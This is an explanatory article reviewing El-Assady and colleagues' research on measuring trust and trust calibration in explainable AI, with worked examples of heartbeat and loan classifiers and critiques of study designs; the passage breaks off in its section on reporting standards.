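# Mennatallah El-Assady and co-authors on evaluating trust in explainable AI

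## What has to be measured when people are asked to trust an explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a branch of computer science that develops methods for showing people why an AI model produced a particular output. A deep neural network computes its output from a very large set of learned numbers, and even its builders cannot tell from those numbers why it produced that output. XAI methods give people something they can understand, such as a highlighted image, a ranking of factors or a few sentences. But a person who cannot check the model usually cannot check the explanation either. Researchers therefore test whether explanations describe models correctly. They also test for trust calibration, which means that people who see the explanations come to trust a system about as much as its reliability justifies.

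Mennatallah El-Assady has worked on these tests with changing groups of colleagues since 2019. Her field is visual analytics, which combines interactive graphics with automated analysis. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists her among the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI and describes her as an assistant professor of computer science at ETH Zürich and head of its Interactive Visualization and Intelligence Augmentation lab. She came to Zürich from the University of Konstanz, where she was a doctoral student and research associate, according to Aalto University's *Menna El-Assady*. She also worked at Ontario Tech University in Canada and held a fellowship at ETH's AI Center. Her professorship began in September 2023, according to the ETH Board's *10 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2023).

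Most of the papers have other first authors, and they offer different kinds of evidence:

- Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*, ran computational tests of five explanation methods.
- Schlegel, Keim and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Explainable AI Techniques on Deep Learning Models*, published a plan for a computational benchmark before running it.
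- Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2020), in *Should We Trust (X)AI?*, combined a conceptual framework with a review of other researchers' user studies.
- Sperrle and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Human-Centered Evaluations in Human-Centered Machine Learning*, published a further review of user studies.
- Beauxis-Aussalet, Behrisch and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Interactive Visualization in Fostering Trust in AI*, wrote a six-page position article.
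- Wall, Matzen and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*, made a conceptual analysis of how design choices affect trust.

### A heartbeat and its explanation

A classifier can label heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal. Each recording is a series of voltages, t = (t₀, t₁, …, tₘ), one per time point, and the classifier gives the whole series one label. A doctor who sees only the label "abnormal" cannot tell which part of the recording led to it. An explainer, meaning an explanation method applied to a particular model, computes a second series, r = (r₀, r₁, …, rₘ), with one relevance score per time point. A higher score rᵢ is supposed to mean that the voltage tᵢ mattered more to the label. Software can then colour a plot of the recording by score, so that the doctor sees one stretch marked in red.

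Schlegel and colleagues, whose 2019 tests included a set of heartbeat recordings, write the explainer as a function of the recording and the model. The model has to be an input because a method that highlighted the same part of a recording regardless of what the classifier did would describe the heartbeats rather than the classifier.

Four things are now in play, and both researchers and users easily confuse them.

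| | What it means here | How one could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable model | The classifier labels recordings correctly | Compare its labels with sound diagnoses on recordings it has not seen |
| Trust in the model | The doctor is willing to believe the labels or act on them | Ask her, or watch what she does with them |
| Faithful explanation | The relevance scores match what the classifier actually used | Alter the high-scoring time points and see whether accuracy falls |
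| Trust in the explanation | The doctor believes that the scores describe the classifier correctly | Ask about the scores separately from the labels |

Suppose the hospital that supplied the training data recorded most of its sick patients on one old machine, which leaves a small blip at the start of every trace. A classifier trained on those data may rely on the blip, and would then do well at that hospital but badly everywhere else. An explainer that assigns all the relevance to the blip is entirely faithful, even though the model is bad. In this case the explanation helps the doctor, who can see that a blip before the first beat has nothing to do with the heart.

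Suppose a doctor uses a classifier that relies on a medically sensible feature, the width of the tall spike in each heartbeat, but misses every abnormality that shows up elsewhere in the trace. Each explanation would be faithful to the classifier and seem medically sound, but none would show her which patients the classifier misses. Sperrle and colleagues make the general point that an explanation of a single output can be correct and still mislead users, because it does not reveal where the model falls short.

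A different explainer for the classifier that relies on the blip might spread its relevance scores over the tall spike, where a cardiologist would look anyway. The doctor would find the picture convincing, even though it is wrong about the classifier. Her trust in the explanation would rise, and her trust in the model probably would too, but neither increase would be justified. Some experimental evidence supports this worry. Sperrle and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Eiband and colleagues found little difference in trust between people given real explanations and people given placebic ones, which are worded like explanations but carry no information about the model's decision.

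In *Opening the “black box” with explainable AI*, a 2026 interview with the Greek journalism organisation iMEdD, El-Assady said that an explanation must be both faithful and comprehensible. She also described a division of labour that helps explain why the four things get mixed up. Machine learning researchers concentrate on faithfulness and often produce explanations that non-experts cannot follow, while researchers who start from the user produce explanations that are easy to understand but cannot be guaranteed to be accurate.

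In user studies, researchers usually add explanations and then ask whether trust in the system has risen. Sperrle and colleagues object that if users cannot verify an explanation, it cannot settle their doubts about the model and only shifts those doubts to the explanation, "explaining a black box with a black box". They argue that researchers should separately measure trust in the explanation and how well calibrated that trust is.

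### Measuring trust

Studies most often measure trust with a rating scale. Participants use a system and then mark how much they agree with a set of statements, often from 1 to 5. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) collects examples of the questions from medical studies, including "Do you trust the AI assistance?" and a question about the participant's trust level in "this AI model". Both questions are about the model, so a doctor could answer them without having looked at the explanation.

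Recent studies still use such scales. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) compared three versions of an AI tool that comments on code changes. Mean trust was 3.99 out of 5 with full explanations tied to specific code changes, 3.77 in an intermediate condition and 3.41 with little or no explanation. The difference between the highest and lowest scores was statistically significant. One of the seven items asked whether the system "can perform the task better than a novice human user", a claim about its competence that could be true or false. Explanations strengthened such beliefs, but we can't tell from the scores whether the tool deserved the higher level of trust or the lower one.

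*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) examines how explanations raise trust. Participants saw XAI graphics with or without accompanying text written by a language model. The text raised ratings of perceived understanding by 0.351 points and of perceived trust by 0.255 points. The hypothesis was that feeling one has understood leads to trust. Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, warn that participants may sincerely report understanding and then answer follow-up questions about the system wrongly. They add that an explanation can raise trust merely by making an output look justified. Fluent text beside a chart seems likely to have both effects, so ratings alone are weak evidence that it helped.

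Researchers can test people instead of asking for their opinions. In a forward simulation task, participants see new inputs and predict what the model will output. The doctor might get twenty unlabelled recordings and predict which ones the classifier will call abnormal. If she matches the classifier on sixteen, she scores 80 percent, even if the classifier was wrong about some of them. Sperrle and colleagues call a model simulatable when users can predict its outputs successfully, and they discuss the measure as a proxy for trust.

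Asking people to predict the classifier's labels seems to measure understanding better than trust. A doctor who has worked out that the classifier reacts to the blip will predict its labels perfectly and rightly refuse to use it. The task is still useful because it can catch a convincing but unfaithful explanation. If the picture has persuaded her that the classifier relies on the tall spike, she will mispredict the labels of recordings with a normal spike and a blip, provided the test includes some.

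Weight of advice comes closer to trust as reliance. The participant makes a numerical estimate, sees the model's estimate, and may then revise. The measure is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant travels:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 100, is advised 140 and settles on 130 has a weight of (130 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it fully. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the measure in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), where participants guessed apartment prices before and after they saw a model's prediction. The measure also works in the heartbeat case if the doctor states probabilities. If she puts the chance of an abnormality at 20 percent, the classifier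 puts it at 90 percent and she moves to 55 percent, her weight is 35/70, or 0.5.

The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and unstable when the two are close. A first estimate of 139, advice of 140 and a final estimate of 142 give a weight of 3. More importantly, the formula ignores the right answer. In the first example, the participant's move from 100 to 130 has a weight of 0.75 whether the right answer was 150, which means the error fell from 50 to 20, or 105, which means it rose from 5 to 25. To learn about calibration, a researcher has to compare the weight people give to good and bad advice. Learning about trust in the explanation requires varying the explanation while holding the advice fixed, for instance by giving one group real relevance scores and another group random ones.

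People's ratings of their trust may not match how they act on a system's advice. A cardiologist may rate her trust in the classifier at 4 out of 5 but give its advice almost no weight because she is sure of her own reading. A student may rate his trust at 2 but follow the advice every time because he has no reading of his own. Behaviour depends on the person's confidence and the difficulty of the task as well as on trust, and Sperrle and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people accept recommendations more readily on complex tasks. Sperrle and colleagues prefer measures that don't rely on self-reports, because people give ratings afterwards, from memory, and are influenced by their existing views of AI.

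An average trust rating can hide one person's misplaced trust. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists marked arousals, the brief awakenings that clinicians look for in sleep recordings, by hand and with AI help. Their mean trust was 7.3 for the AI without explanations and 8.8 with them, slightly above the 8.4 they gave their own manual scoring. But one participant performed below par, and those results, together with the participant's own comment, suggested "misplaced trust".

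Other behavioural measures exist, though their value is less clear. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) names its reliance on self-reported trust as a limitation and suggests measuring response times, error correction and eye movements. In *Interactive Visualization for Fostering Trust in ML*, Chau, Endert and colleagues summarise a 2022 seminar at which a working group drew up a longer list, from interaction logs to skin response, but left it to future work to show that any of these measures is suitable. The choice of measure affects what the field can conclude. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a 2024 survey by Rong and colleagues, who found that user studies often disagree about how explanations affect trust, understanding and performance, and attributed the disagreement mainly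 to differences in method.

### Who takes part in an evaluation

Much of this research starts from a classification that Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They sorted evaluations by the people and task involved, and argued that an evaluation should match the claim it is meant to support.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests a system with real users doing real tasks. For the heartbeat classifier, doctors would diagnose patients with the system's help, and the researcher would compare their performance with a sensible baseline. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) describes a similar approach for diagnostic systems in general. The arousal study is an example of this type of evaluation, which is slow and expensive but is the only type carried out in the setting people care about.

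*Human-grounded* evaluation still uses human participants but gives them a simplified task. Lay participants might predict the classifier's label for a few clean traces, a task known as forward simulation, which *Explain To Decide* (2023) lists among the typical experiments. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) notes that a main reason for this approach is the difficulty of recruiting the intended users. Speith and Langer consider it an inexpensive way to learn how people process explanations, but one that offers little insight into specialised settings. For example, how a crowd worker interprets a simplified trace may not match how a cardiologist on a night shift would.

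*Functionally grounded* evaluation uses a formal criterion instead of human participants. Perturbation tests, for example, change the inputs that an explainer ranks as relevant and measure how far the model's accuracy falls. These tests cost the least and avoid small or biased samples of participants, but they don't measure whether anyone understands or trusts the result.

The third type is inexpensive, and it is the natural choice for evaluating faithfulness. Schlegel and colleagues point out that raw time series are so long and hard to read that even domain experts cannot verify an explanation by inspecting it. A doctor can report whether the red patch makes sense to her, but she cannot see whether the classifier used it. Trust has to be measured with people, because what the doctor believes cannot be calculated from the model.

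Designing a study therefore takes more than choosing among the three types. Sperrle and colleagues note that Doshi-Velez and Kim discuss when each type is appropriate but do not work out the design dimensions. These are the properties of a study that its designers can fix, vary or measure, such as the users' expertise or the faithfulness of the explanations they see.

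## A framework for designing trust studies

Sperrle and colleagues sort the design dimensions of a study into five groups: user, explanation, model, task and environment, and study design. They took most of the dimensions from earlier user studies and added some that researchers had defined but not yet tested.

Suppose a bank wants to know whether its loan officers would trust a new AI assistant to the right degree. The assistant reads an application, estimates the chance that the applicant will repay, and recommends approval or refusal. An explainer adds a bar chart of relevance scores for five factors, including income and existing debt. This example is invented, but anyone designing a real study would face the same choices.

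### Planning the loan study

The user group covers personal characteristics (age, gender, cultural background and personality) and experience. Experience has three parts: knowledge of the subject, familiarity with technology in general, and knowledge of machine learning. A loan officer with twenty years in the job may know a great deal about lending but nothing about machine learning. Sperrle and colleagues advise against asking people to rate their own expertise, because non-experts are notoriously bad at it. Researchers should instead ask how long participants have worked in the field and give them test questions. For the loan study, they might recruit 75 loan officers and 75 people who have never worked in lending, and give everyone a short test on credit.

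For explanations, the main dimensions are whether participants see one, how much information it contains, how faithful it is and how much participants trust it. Another dimension is "effectiveness", which in most studies means how well an explanation persuades people to act, so an effective explanation may be a false one. The loan study could have three versions: no chart, a chart with the real relevance scores, and a chart that attaches the same scores to the wrong factors. Both charts should have five bars and the same layout, so that the researchers can tell whether participants are responding to the chart's faithfulness or to the amount of information in it.

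Among the model dimensions, the difference between quality and observed quality is easy to overlook. Quality is the model's accuracy on test data not used in training, while observed quality is its accuracy on the cases shown to participants. Suppose the researchers tell participants that the assistant is right on 75 percent of the test data, but it is right on only 10 of the 20 applications in the study. Participants will probably notice and lower their trust midway, and the results will mix their reaction to the chart with their reaction to the assistant being less accurate than they were told. The researchers should therefore choose 20 past loans of which the assistant gets 15 right.

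The task group starts with what people use the system for. Sperrle and colleagues list seven kinds of task in order of difficulty: applying a model, understanding it, simulating it, diagnosing its faults, refining it, justifying its decisions and comparing it with others. An officer who takes the assistant's advice is applying the model, but one who must give a rejected customer a reason is justifying a decision and needs more from the explanation. The group also includes two scales for what is at stake.

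| Score | Impact: how many people a decision affects | Criticality: how severely it can affect them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | One | Marginal |
| 2 | Some | Significant |
| 3 | Many | Troublesome |
| 4 | All | Livelihood |
| 5 | (not used) | Extreme |

Sperrle and colleagues give the example of a bug that made Amazon's voice assistant Alexa laugh at random. They class it as high impact and low criticality because it affected many people but harmed nobody. A car autopilot failure has high criticality and low impact, while a plane autopilot failure is high on both.

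A loan assistant used across a whole bank would plausibly score 3 for impact and 4 for criticality. But the study uses old applications, so nobody gains or loses a loan and the impact inside the study is 0. Officers may therefore accept advice that they would question at work. The researchers could reduce this difference, but not remove it, by making officers defend their decisions to a supervisor. The scales are also imprecise. The definitions don't set a boundary between "some" people and "many", so two researchers could score the same system differently.

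The last group, study design, includes time pressure, the effort participants have to make, the help or distraction around them and the choice of trust measure. If officers normally have ten minutes per application, participants should have ten minutes too. Weight of advice suits this study, as long as the researchers calculate it separately for the 15 good recommendations and the 5 bad ones. They should also ask participants whether they believe the chart.

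Three versions of the explanation and two levels of expertise make six groups of 25 people. If the researchers also varied the assistant's accuracy, the stakes and the time pressure, with two levels of each, they would need 48 groups and 1,200 people. Half would be loan officers, and few banks could supply 600. So researchers have to fix most dimensions, and their findings hold only for the values they chose. The framework makes those choices easy to report, but it has no rule for deciding which dimensions to vary.

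### How bias and trust move through a system

Sperrle and colleagues also propose a dependency model, which is a map of who and what an explained output depends on. For the loan assistant, it would run as follows:

1. A research group invents a class of model, such as a type of neural network. The framework calls this group the model provider.
2. The bank supplies records of past loans, which makes it the data provider.
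3. A software company trains a model of that class on the bank's records. The company is the model instance provider.
4. The trained model produces an output for each application.
5. An explainer takes some combination of the training data, the trained model and the output, and produces relevance scores. It has providers of its own: the people who invented the explanation method and the people who set it up for this model.
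6. The loan officer sees the relevance scores, the output and sometimes the training data.

One organisation may fill all of these roles, or each may belong to a different one with its own interests.

Bias carries forward along this chain. Suppose the bank used to charge higher interest in one district, so more borrowers there defaulted. A model trained on the records learns that living in the district predicts default and recommends refusing applicants who live there. A faithful explainer will give the district a high relevance score in their cases, and an alert officer may notice, but this doesn't make the model any fairer. Sperrle and colleagues stress that transparency can reveal a bias without reducing it, and that explanations may even make users less aware of bias.

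That second effect can occur even when every explanation is faithful. Most applicants live elsewhere, and their charts correctly show that income and debt determined the decision. An officer who has read forty such charts will reasonably conclude that the assistant judges people on their finances. The unfairness appears only when someone compares decisions across districts.

Sperrle and colleagues argue that trust builds in the opposite direction. In their view, people usually come to trust concrete outputs they can see rather than abstract things. The officer first notices that the recommendations seem sound and the charts seem to make sense. She then begins to trust the model and the explainer, and eventually the company that supplied them. Her earlier experiences can speed this up or slow it down at every step. She may distrust neural networks because she had a bad experience with one,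 and still think well of the company.

They therefore advise researchers not to tell participants who made a system unless the study can measure the effect of knowing this. Imagine that, without a company name on the screen, average trust is 3.0 out of 5 without the chart and 3.6 with it. With a famous name, the averages might be 4.2 and 4.3. Researchers who showed everyone the name would wrongly conclude that the chart hardly matters, because the name had left little room for trust to rise. To separate the effects of the name and the chart, they would need four groups, one for each combination of showing or hiding them. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), a study of a university's own chatbot, treats the university's logo and colours as cues for trust. It also cites earlier work showing that customers' trust in a company influences their trust in its service chatbot.

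### Problems with the framework

Sperrle and colleagues propose an order in which trust builds but do not measure it. Some evidence fits that order poorly. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Among people who knew of ChatGPT but did not use it, 54 percent ranked it among their three most trusted platforms, and for Gemini the figure was 60 percent. These people apparently trusted a name before they had any outputs to judge. The results for Claude fit the proposed order better, since 41 percent of non-users who knew of it and 76 percent of its users ranked it in their top three. But people may also choose an assistant they already trust, and a survey taken at one time cannot show whether trust or use came first. A top-three ranking is also relative, so someone who trusts no platform very much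 can still rank one highly.

Chau and colleagues summarise a 2022 seminar at Dagstuhl, the German computer science centre. One working group there included Polo Chau and Daniel Keim, who had both worked on the 2020 framework. The group described relationship-based trust, which starts with people and institutions. For example, someone may trust a car because an engineer certified it, without knowing anything about its mechanics. Evidence-based trust comes from facts such as error rates. A loan officer whose employer has just installed an assistant will probably begin with relationship-based trust, because she knows her employer chose it but hasn't seen any of its outputs. The outputs-first order may describe people who try a tool by choice better than people who are given one at work.

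The dependency model also leaves out feedback loops, as its authors acknowledge. This omission is serious in lending, because the bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. An applicant whom the assistant wrongly rejects therefore leaves no record of the mistake. The officers' decisions then become next year's training data, so a bias that was passed along to the officers gets back into the data. In *A Survey of Human-Centered Evaluations in Human-Centered Machine Learning* (2021), Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues concluded that an early version of their coding scheme, also in five groups, had focused too much on models and explanations and too little on interaction. They rebuilt it around four aspects: study setup, models, interactions and results. The new scheme records what users can change in a model and when, so researchers can at least use it to describe such loops.

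A third problem is how Sperrle and colleagues define a trustworthy model. They say a model can be considered trustworthy when it is interpretable, meaning that users can understand why the system behaves as it does, and when it is correct "according to user beliefs". Both conditions depend on the user. If one officer believes the assistant is correct and her colleague does not, the assistant is trustworthy only for her. A false but convincing chart could make it trustworthy for both. Under this definition, trust calibration has no purpose, because there is nothing outside people's beliefs to calibrate trust against.

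The authors say they recorded terms as other researchers had used them, without resolving conflicts or overlaps, and left refinement to later work. They also call the dependency model preliminary. This is a fair defence of a literature review, although the wording about user beliefs appears in their own list of definitions. The problem is limited because the framework also includes the model's accuracy on test data and the faithfulness of the explanation, neither of which depends on what users think. Researchers can compare trust with these measures and ignore the word "trustworthiness". The 2021 survey again left the conflicting terms unresolved.

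### Systems that score their users

A year before the framework, several of the same researchers studied how far a system should trust its users. In *Human Trust Modeling for Bias Mitigation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Sperrle, Schlegel and colleagues consider systems whose users can change the model directly and so can introduce their own biases. They propose that the system keep a trust score for each user and limit drastic changes until the user has been consistent.

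Suppose the bank lets officers correct the loan assistant's past recommendations so that it can learn from the corrections. Each officer starts with a score based on expertise. The score rises if her corrections are precise, meaning coherent with one another, and falls if she seems to be changing things at random. Accuracy, meaning agreement with the training data and other users, counts for less because the training data may be biased. She could also raise her score by answering questions about how the model works. If her score is low, the system might suggest other cases to look at or offer alternative corrections. In extreme cases it might block her changes, although El-Assady and her co-authors doubt that machines will be able to overrule experts decisively in the near future.

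The paper is a position statement with no experiment, and Sperrle and colleagues warn that their proposal has "high user-frustration potential". They want systems to show users their scores and explain any change, because people who stop believing in the score will not accept the limits that come with it. They also worry about malicious users who are deliberately precise but inaccurate. But an officer who consistently corrects the assistant's bias against one district would also be precise and would also disagree with the training data. From her corrections alone, the system could not distinguish her from someone who was consistently adding a bias.

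### Design choices that raise trust without earning it

At the 2022 seminar, El-Assady belonged to another working group, which studied how interface design can manipulate trust. The group coined the term "trust junk" for design choices that are meant to raise trust but have no real connection to the data, the model or the decision. One of its examples, Chau and colleagues report, was a message that five other people in the organisation had accepted a recommendation that day. Such a message may reassure a user or put unfair pressure on her.

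The group's ideas became a full paper in 2024. Wall, Matzen and colleagues, in *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*, collected nine common claims about what fosters trust, and compared design choices to knobs that a designer can turn up or down. They sorted the claims into three knobs:

- Model design and explanation covers accuracy, transparency, uncertainty and provenance, meaning where the data or model came from.
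- Visual representation covers how fully a chart shows the data, how many views there are and how pleasant the system is to use.
- Social engineering covers interactivity and social cues, such as a human-like assistant.

For each claim, El-Assady and her co-authors describe a good outcome, an accidental distortion and an "evil" use. Displaying an assistant's accuracy figure can give people sensible expectations, but it can also lead them to overlook its errors, and a dishonest designer can invent the figure. The logo of a respected organisation may be trust junk if it has nothing to do with how the model works. A designer can also do harm unintentionally, as in their example of an insurance adviser that shows so much information that customers ignore most of it and rely on a simple five-star rating.

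The most concrete evidence Wall and colleagues discuss comes from a 2022 study of COVID-19 forecasts by Lace Padilla and colleagues. Participants most trusted charts that showed either a single forecast or a 95 percent confidence interval, but they predicted the trend in deaths poorly from those charts. When the researchers changed the label on the interval to 25, 50 or 99 percent, trust did not change in proportion. Charts with six to nine forecasts from different groups did relatively well on both trust and prediction, and adding more forecasts did not improve the results. The most trusted design may therefore not be the most helpful. Wall and colleagues acknowledge that their framework as a whole still needs validation.

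Some of that testing has since begun. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted Black men would fail the American bar exam and everyone else would pass. Because most candidates pass, the model was 93.7 percent accurate, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been 94.8 percent accurate. Eighty-three participants judged eight candidates with the model's help. One group saw each candidate's profile, the prediction and some background on the model, including the prestigious university that developed it. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All the added information was correct, but none of it showed how the model made its predictions.

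The participants with the most information followed the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent in the other two groups. Their average trust score was 25.3, against 16.8 in the group with the least information. In that group, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either other group. Nobody worked out exactly what the model was doing. The experiment is small, but it supports the claim that true but irrelevant detail can raise trust in a bad model. It cannot show how much a developer's name contributes, because all three groups saw the name.

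### When users already trust too much

Much of this research began from the assumption that people are reluctant to use AI and need reasons to trust it. Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) think this no longer describes many users. Their research agenda, *Healthy skepticism in AI*, came out of a later Dagstuhl seminar. El-Assady is not among its five authors, but one of them, Michael Behrisch, worked with her on the 2021 position article about visualization and trust. The paper describes clinicians who unconditionally accepted a treatment model's predictions, including some that the researchers knew were wrong. The system explained its predictions with a gallery of similar patients. The people who had helped build the system liked the gallery, but the wider audience did not use it.

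This is a problem for the loan study too. A paid participant will probably look at the chart, but a busy officer who already trusts the assistant may never do so. Marai and colleagues want designers to show a model's limits without waiting for users to explore them. One system they describe uses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon to show how much data supported a recommendation. It also shows a second prediction, based on the most similar past patients, to make the clinician pause. They want researchers to find similar ways to signal when a model fails or has become less accurate since its release, without disrupting people's work.

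El-Assady and her co-authors draw mainly on their own experience as evidence, and they present the agenda as a set of questions. A warning icon is also a design choice that affects trust, so it needs the same testing as an explanation. Suppose officers follow 90 percent of the loan assistant's good recommendations and 80 percent of its bad ones. If an icon lowers those figures to 70 and 60 percent, officers have become more sceptical but no better at telling good advice from bad. If the figures fall to 88 and 50 percent, the icon has improved their calibration.

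## What the reviews of user studies found

For the literature review behind their 2020 framework, Sperrle and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of papers from 2015 to 2019 in human-computer interaction, visualization and machine learning for words such as "trust", "explanation" and "transparency". They discarded any that did not involve machine learning or had no user evaluation. That removed every paper from ICML, a major machine learning conference, and from FAT*, a conference on fairness and accountability. Many papers remained, so they also dropped those without interactivity and those that covered relatively few dimensions.

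For each remaining paper, the coders recorded which dimensions the researchers had fixed, measured or varied. They started with eight papers chosen at random and revised their guidelines until they agreed. One person then coded the rest, consulting the others when a new dimension came up. A second coder might have read some of those papers differently. Dropping the narrower studies probably also makes the field look more thorough than it was.

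### Who measured trust in the explanation

Sperrle and colleagues separated comparative studies, which test conditions against each other, from application papers, which present a new system. They found 21 comparative studies in 19 publications, one of which reported three experiments. The studies had between 20 and 1,994 participants, with a median of 160.

Seventeen of the 21 studies included explanations. Fifteen of the 21 measured trust in the model, but only 3 of the 17 measured trust in the explanation. Two studies varied how faithful the explanation was. Most of the studies therefore could not show whether participants believed the explanations or would have noticed a false one.

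Many of the experiments concerned recommendations or social media feeds, where little is at stake. Sperrle and colleagues concede that faithfulness may matter less there. An expert looking for faults in a model needs an explanation that follows its workings closely, but someone choosing a film may be better served by a simple example. They add that wrong explanations can still mislead people. A false reason for suggesting a film may only lead someone to watch a dull one, but people also use such reasons to correct their feeds, and if the reason is false they will change the wrong setting.

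The 35 application papers all came from visualization research. Just over half (18) presented systems for people with a high level of machine learning expertise. Most developers demonstrated their explanations on a data set without testing them further. Only one paper compared people with and without explanations, and only one discussed faithfulness. The review's table lists participant numbers for eight of the papers, ranging from 6 to 24. Many developers named trustworthiness or a similar property as a design goal, but they rarely checked whether users found the system trustworthy.

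### The placebic-explanation experiment

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) made one of the few attempts to vary what an explanation contained, in a small experiment reported in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They borrowed the idea from a 1978 study in which a researcher asked people at a library photocopier if she could go first. When the request was small, 60 percent agreed if she gave no reason, 94 percent if she claimed to be in a rush, and 93 percent if she said "because I have to make copies", which is not a real reason.

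Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a mock-up of a nutrition app and asked them to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended salad and offered two alternatives. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw placebic ones and ten saw real ones. In the real version, the app asked for the mother's age, weight and height so that it could calculate her minimum calorie intake and other figures. In the placebic version, it asked for them "because the algorithm takes them into account".

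| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median answer to that question, from 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

On the four other questions about trust, the placebic and real groups had the same median. Because the groups were so small, Eiband and colleagues describe the results without testing them statistically. The salad result could easily be luck. If four out of twenty people were going to choose salad anyway, chance would put all four in the same group about 9 percent of the time. The participants were also all German and had a background in IT.

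The design has two further weaknesses. First, the app had no working algorithm, so even the "real" explanations described something that did not exist. The experiment compared detailed text with empty text rather than faithful explanations with unfaithful ones. Second, the placebic text promised that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". All four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to the promise.

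Based on their experiment, Eiband and colleagues suggest that researchers compare real explanations with placebic ones as well as with none, which is still sound advice. If the comparison group sees no explanation, any extra trust could come from the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

Later experiments give a mixed picture of how persuasive bad explanations are. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) used an assistant that teaches chess, and concluded that most explanations make users more satisfied regardless of quality or correctness. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues compared plausible but unfaithful explanations, which they call "bogus", with no explanation. Participants judged whether a Eurovision song was a winner or a loser. They tended to follow their own intuition, and fewer of those who saw bogus explanations followed the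 AI than of those who saw none. The two results are compatible, since a person can like an explanation and still ignore the advice. People may also trust their own taste in songs more than their judgement of a stranger's diet.

### A second review, with smaller studies

In their 2021 survey, Sperrle and colleagues examined systems that let people interact with a machine learning model. They collected 121 papers from 2012 to 2020 and kept 67, which reported 71 experiments. They most often excluded a paper because its authors had demonstrated the system themselves without feedback from outside experts. They shared the coding more widely this time. Pairs of authors coded 12 trial papers, all six coded another two, and they met weekly to keep their judgements consistent.

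They found that researchers had measured trust in the model in seven experiments, usually with rating scales, and trust in the explanation in four. The survey's table lists another 12 papers that gave trust in the model as a motivation but did not evaluate it. At least two of these describe El-Assady's own earlier work with colleagues on systems for sorting documents by topic.

According to the text, nobody measured or evaluated faithfulness, but the table lists one paper, by Coppers and colleagues, in which it was a "measured condition". That paper tested a translation tool with and without one of its explanatory graphics. Removing a graphic gives users less information, but it doesn't make the remaining explanation false, so the text's count of zero seems closer to the truth.

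| | Sperrle and colleagues, 2020 review (comparative studies) | Sperrle and colleagues, 2021 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 21 studies | 71 experiments |
| Where the papers appeared | Conferences on human-computer interaction and recommender systems | Mostly visualization journals and conferences |
| Median number of participants | 160 | 6 |
| Measured trust in the model | 15 | 7 |
| Measured trust in the explanation | 3 | 4 |
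| Varied faithfulness | 2 | 0 or 1 |

These figures differ mainly because the two reviews covered different fields. Visualization researchers often build a complex tool for a few specialists, while researchers in human-computer interaction more often recruit large groups online and ask them about a simple task. The figures do not mean that researchers lost interest in trust between the two reviews, since the periods overlap and at least one paper, by Cheng and colleagues, appears in both.

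The counts also leave out what the experiments found. In one experiment in the 2021 survey, Smith-Renner and colleagues tested explanations of a low-quality model. The explanations reduced trust, as good calibration requires when a model is poor. Letting people give feedback raised trust, and some participants thought the model was learning from them even though it could not. This experiment is counted the same way as one in which explanations made people trust a bad model more. Sperrle and colleagues did not combine effect sizes in the 2020 review either. Their figures are good evidence of what researchers neglected to measure, but not of whether explanations work.

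### What six experts can show

A study with six people can be a good way to find faults in a design. If a control confuses one user in three, the chance that it will confuse at least one of six participants is 1 − (2/3)⁶, or about 91 percent.

Estimating an effect on trust takes far more people. Suppose six experts use a system with explanations and six use it without, and their trust ratings have a standard deviation of 1 on a five-point scale. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the groups would extend about 1.3 points in each direction, so researchers could not distinguish the 0.58-point difference in the code review experiment from zero. They would need about 64 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a point.

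Few projects can recruit 128 radiologists or fraud investigators. Sperrle and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing parts of an expert system on non-experts where possible, without assuming that experts would respond the same way. They also describe a two-stage method from El-Assady's work on topic models, programs that group documents by subject. Small groups of experts first used her systems to improve a model. Independent annotators then rated the topics from the improved and original models without knowing which was which. The second stage gives better evidence that the models improved but does not test whether the experts trusted them to the right degree.

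### The checklist and the reporting template

Sperrle and colleagues often had trouble working out what had happened in a study. Some papers did not make clear who took part, what participants had to do or what the study was meant to measure. The papers reported participants' ages for only 20 percent of the experiments and gender for 31 percent. For 35 percent, they gave no information about whether participants were trained beforehand.

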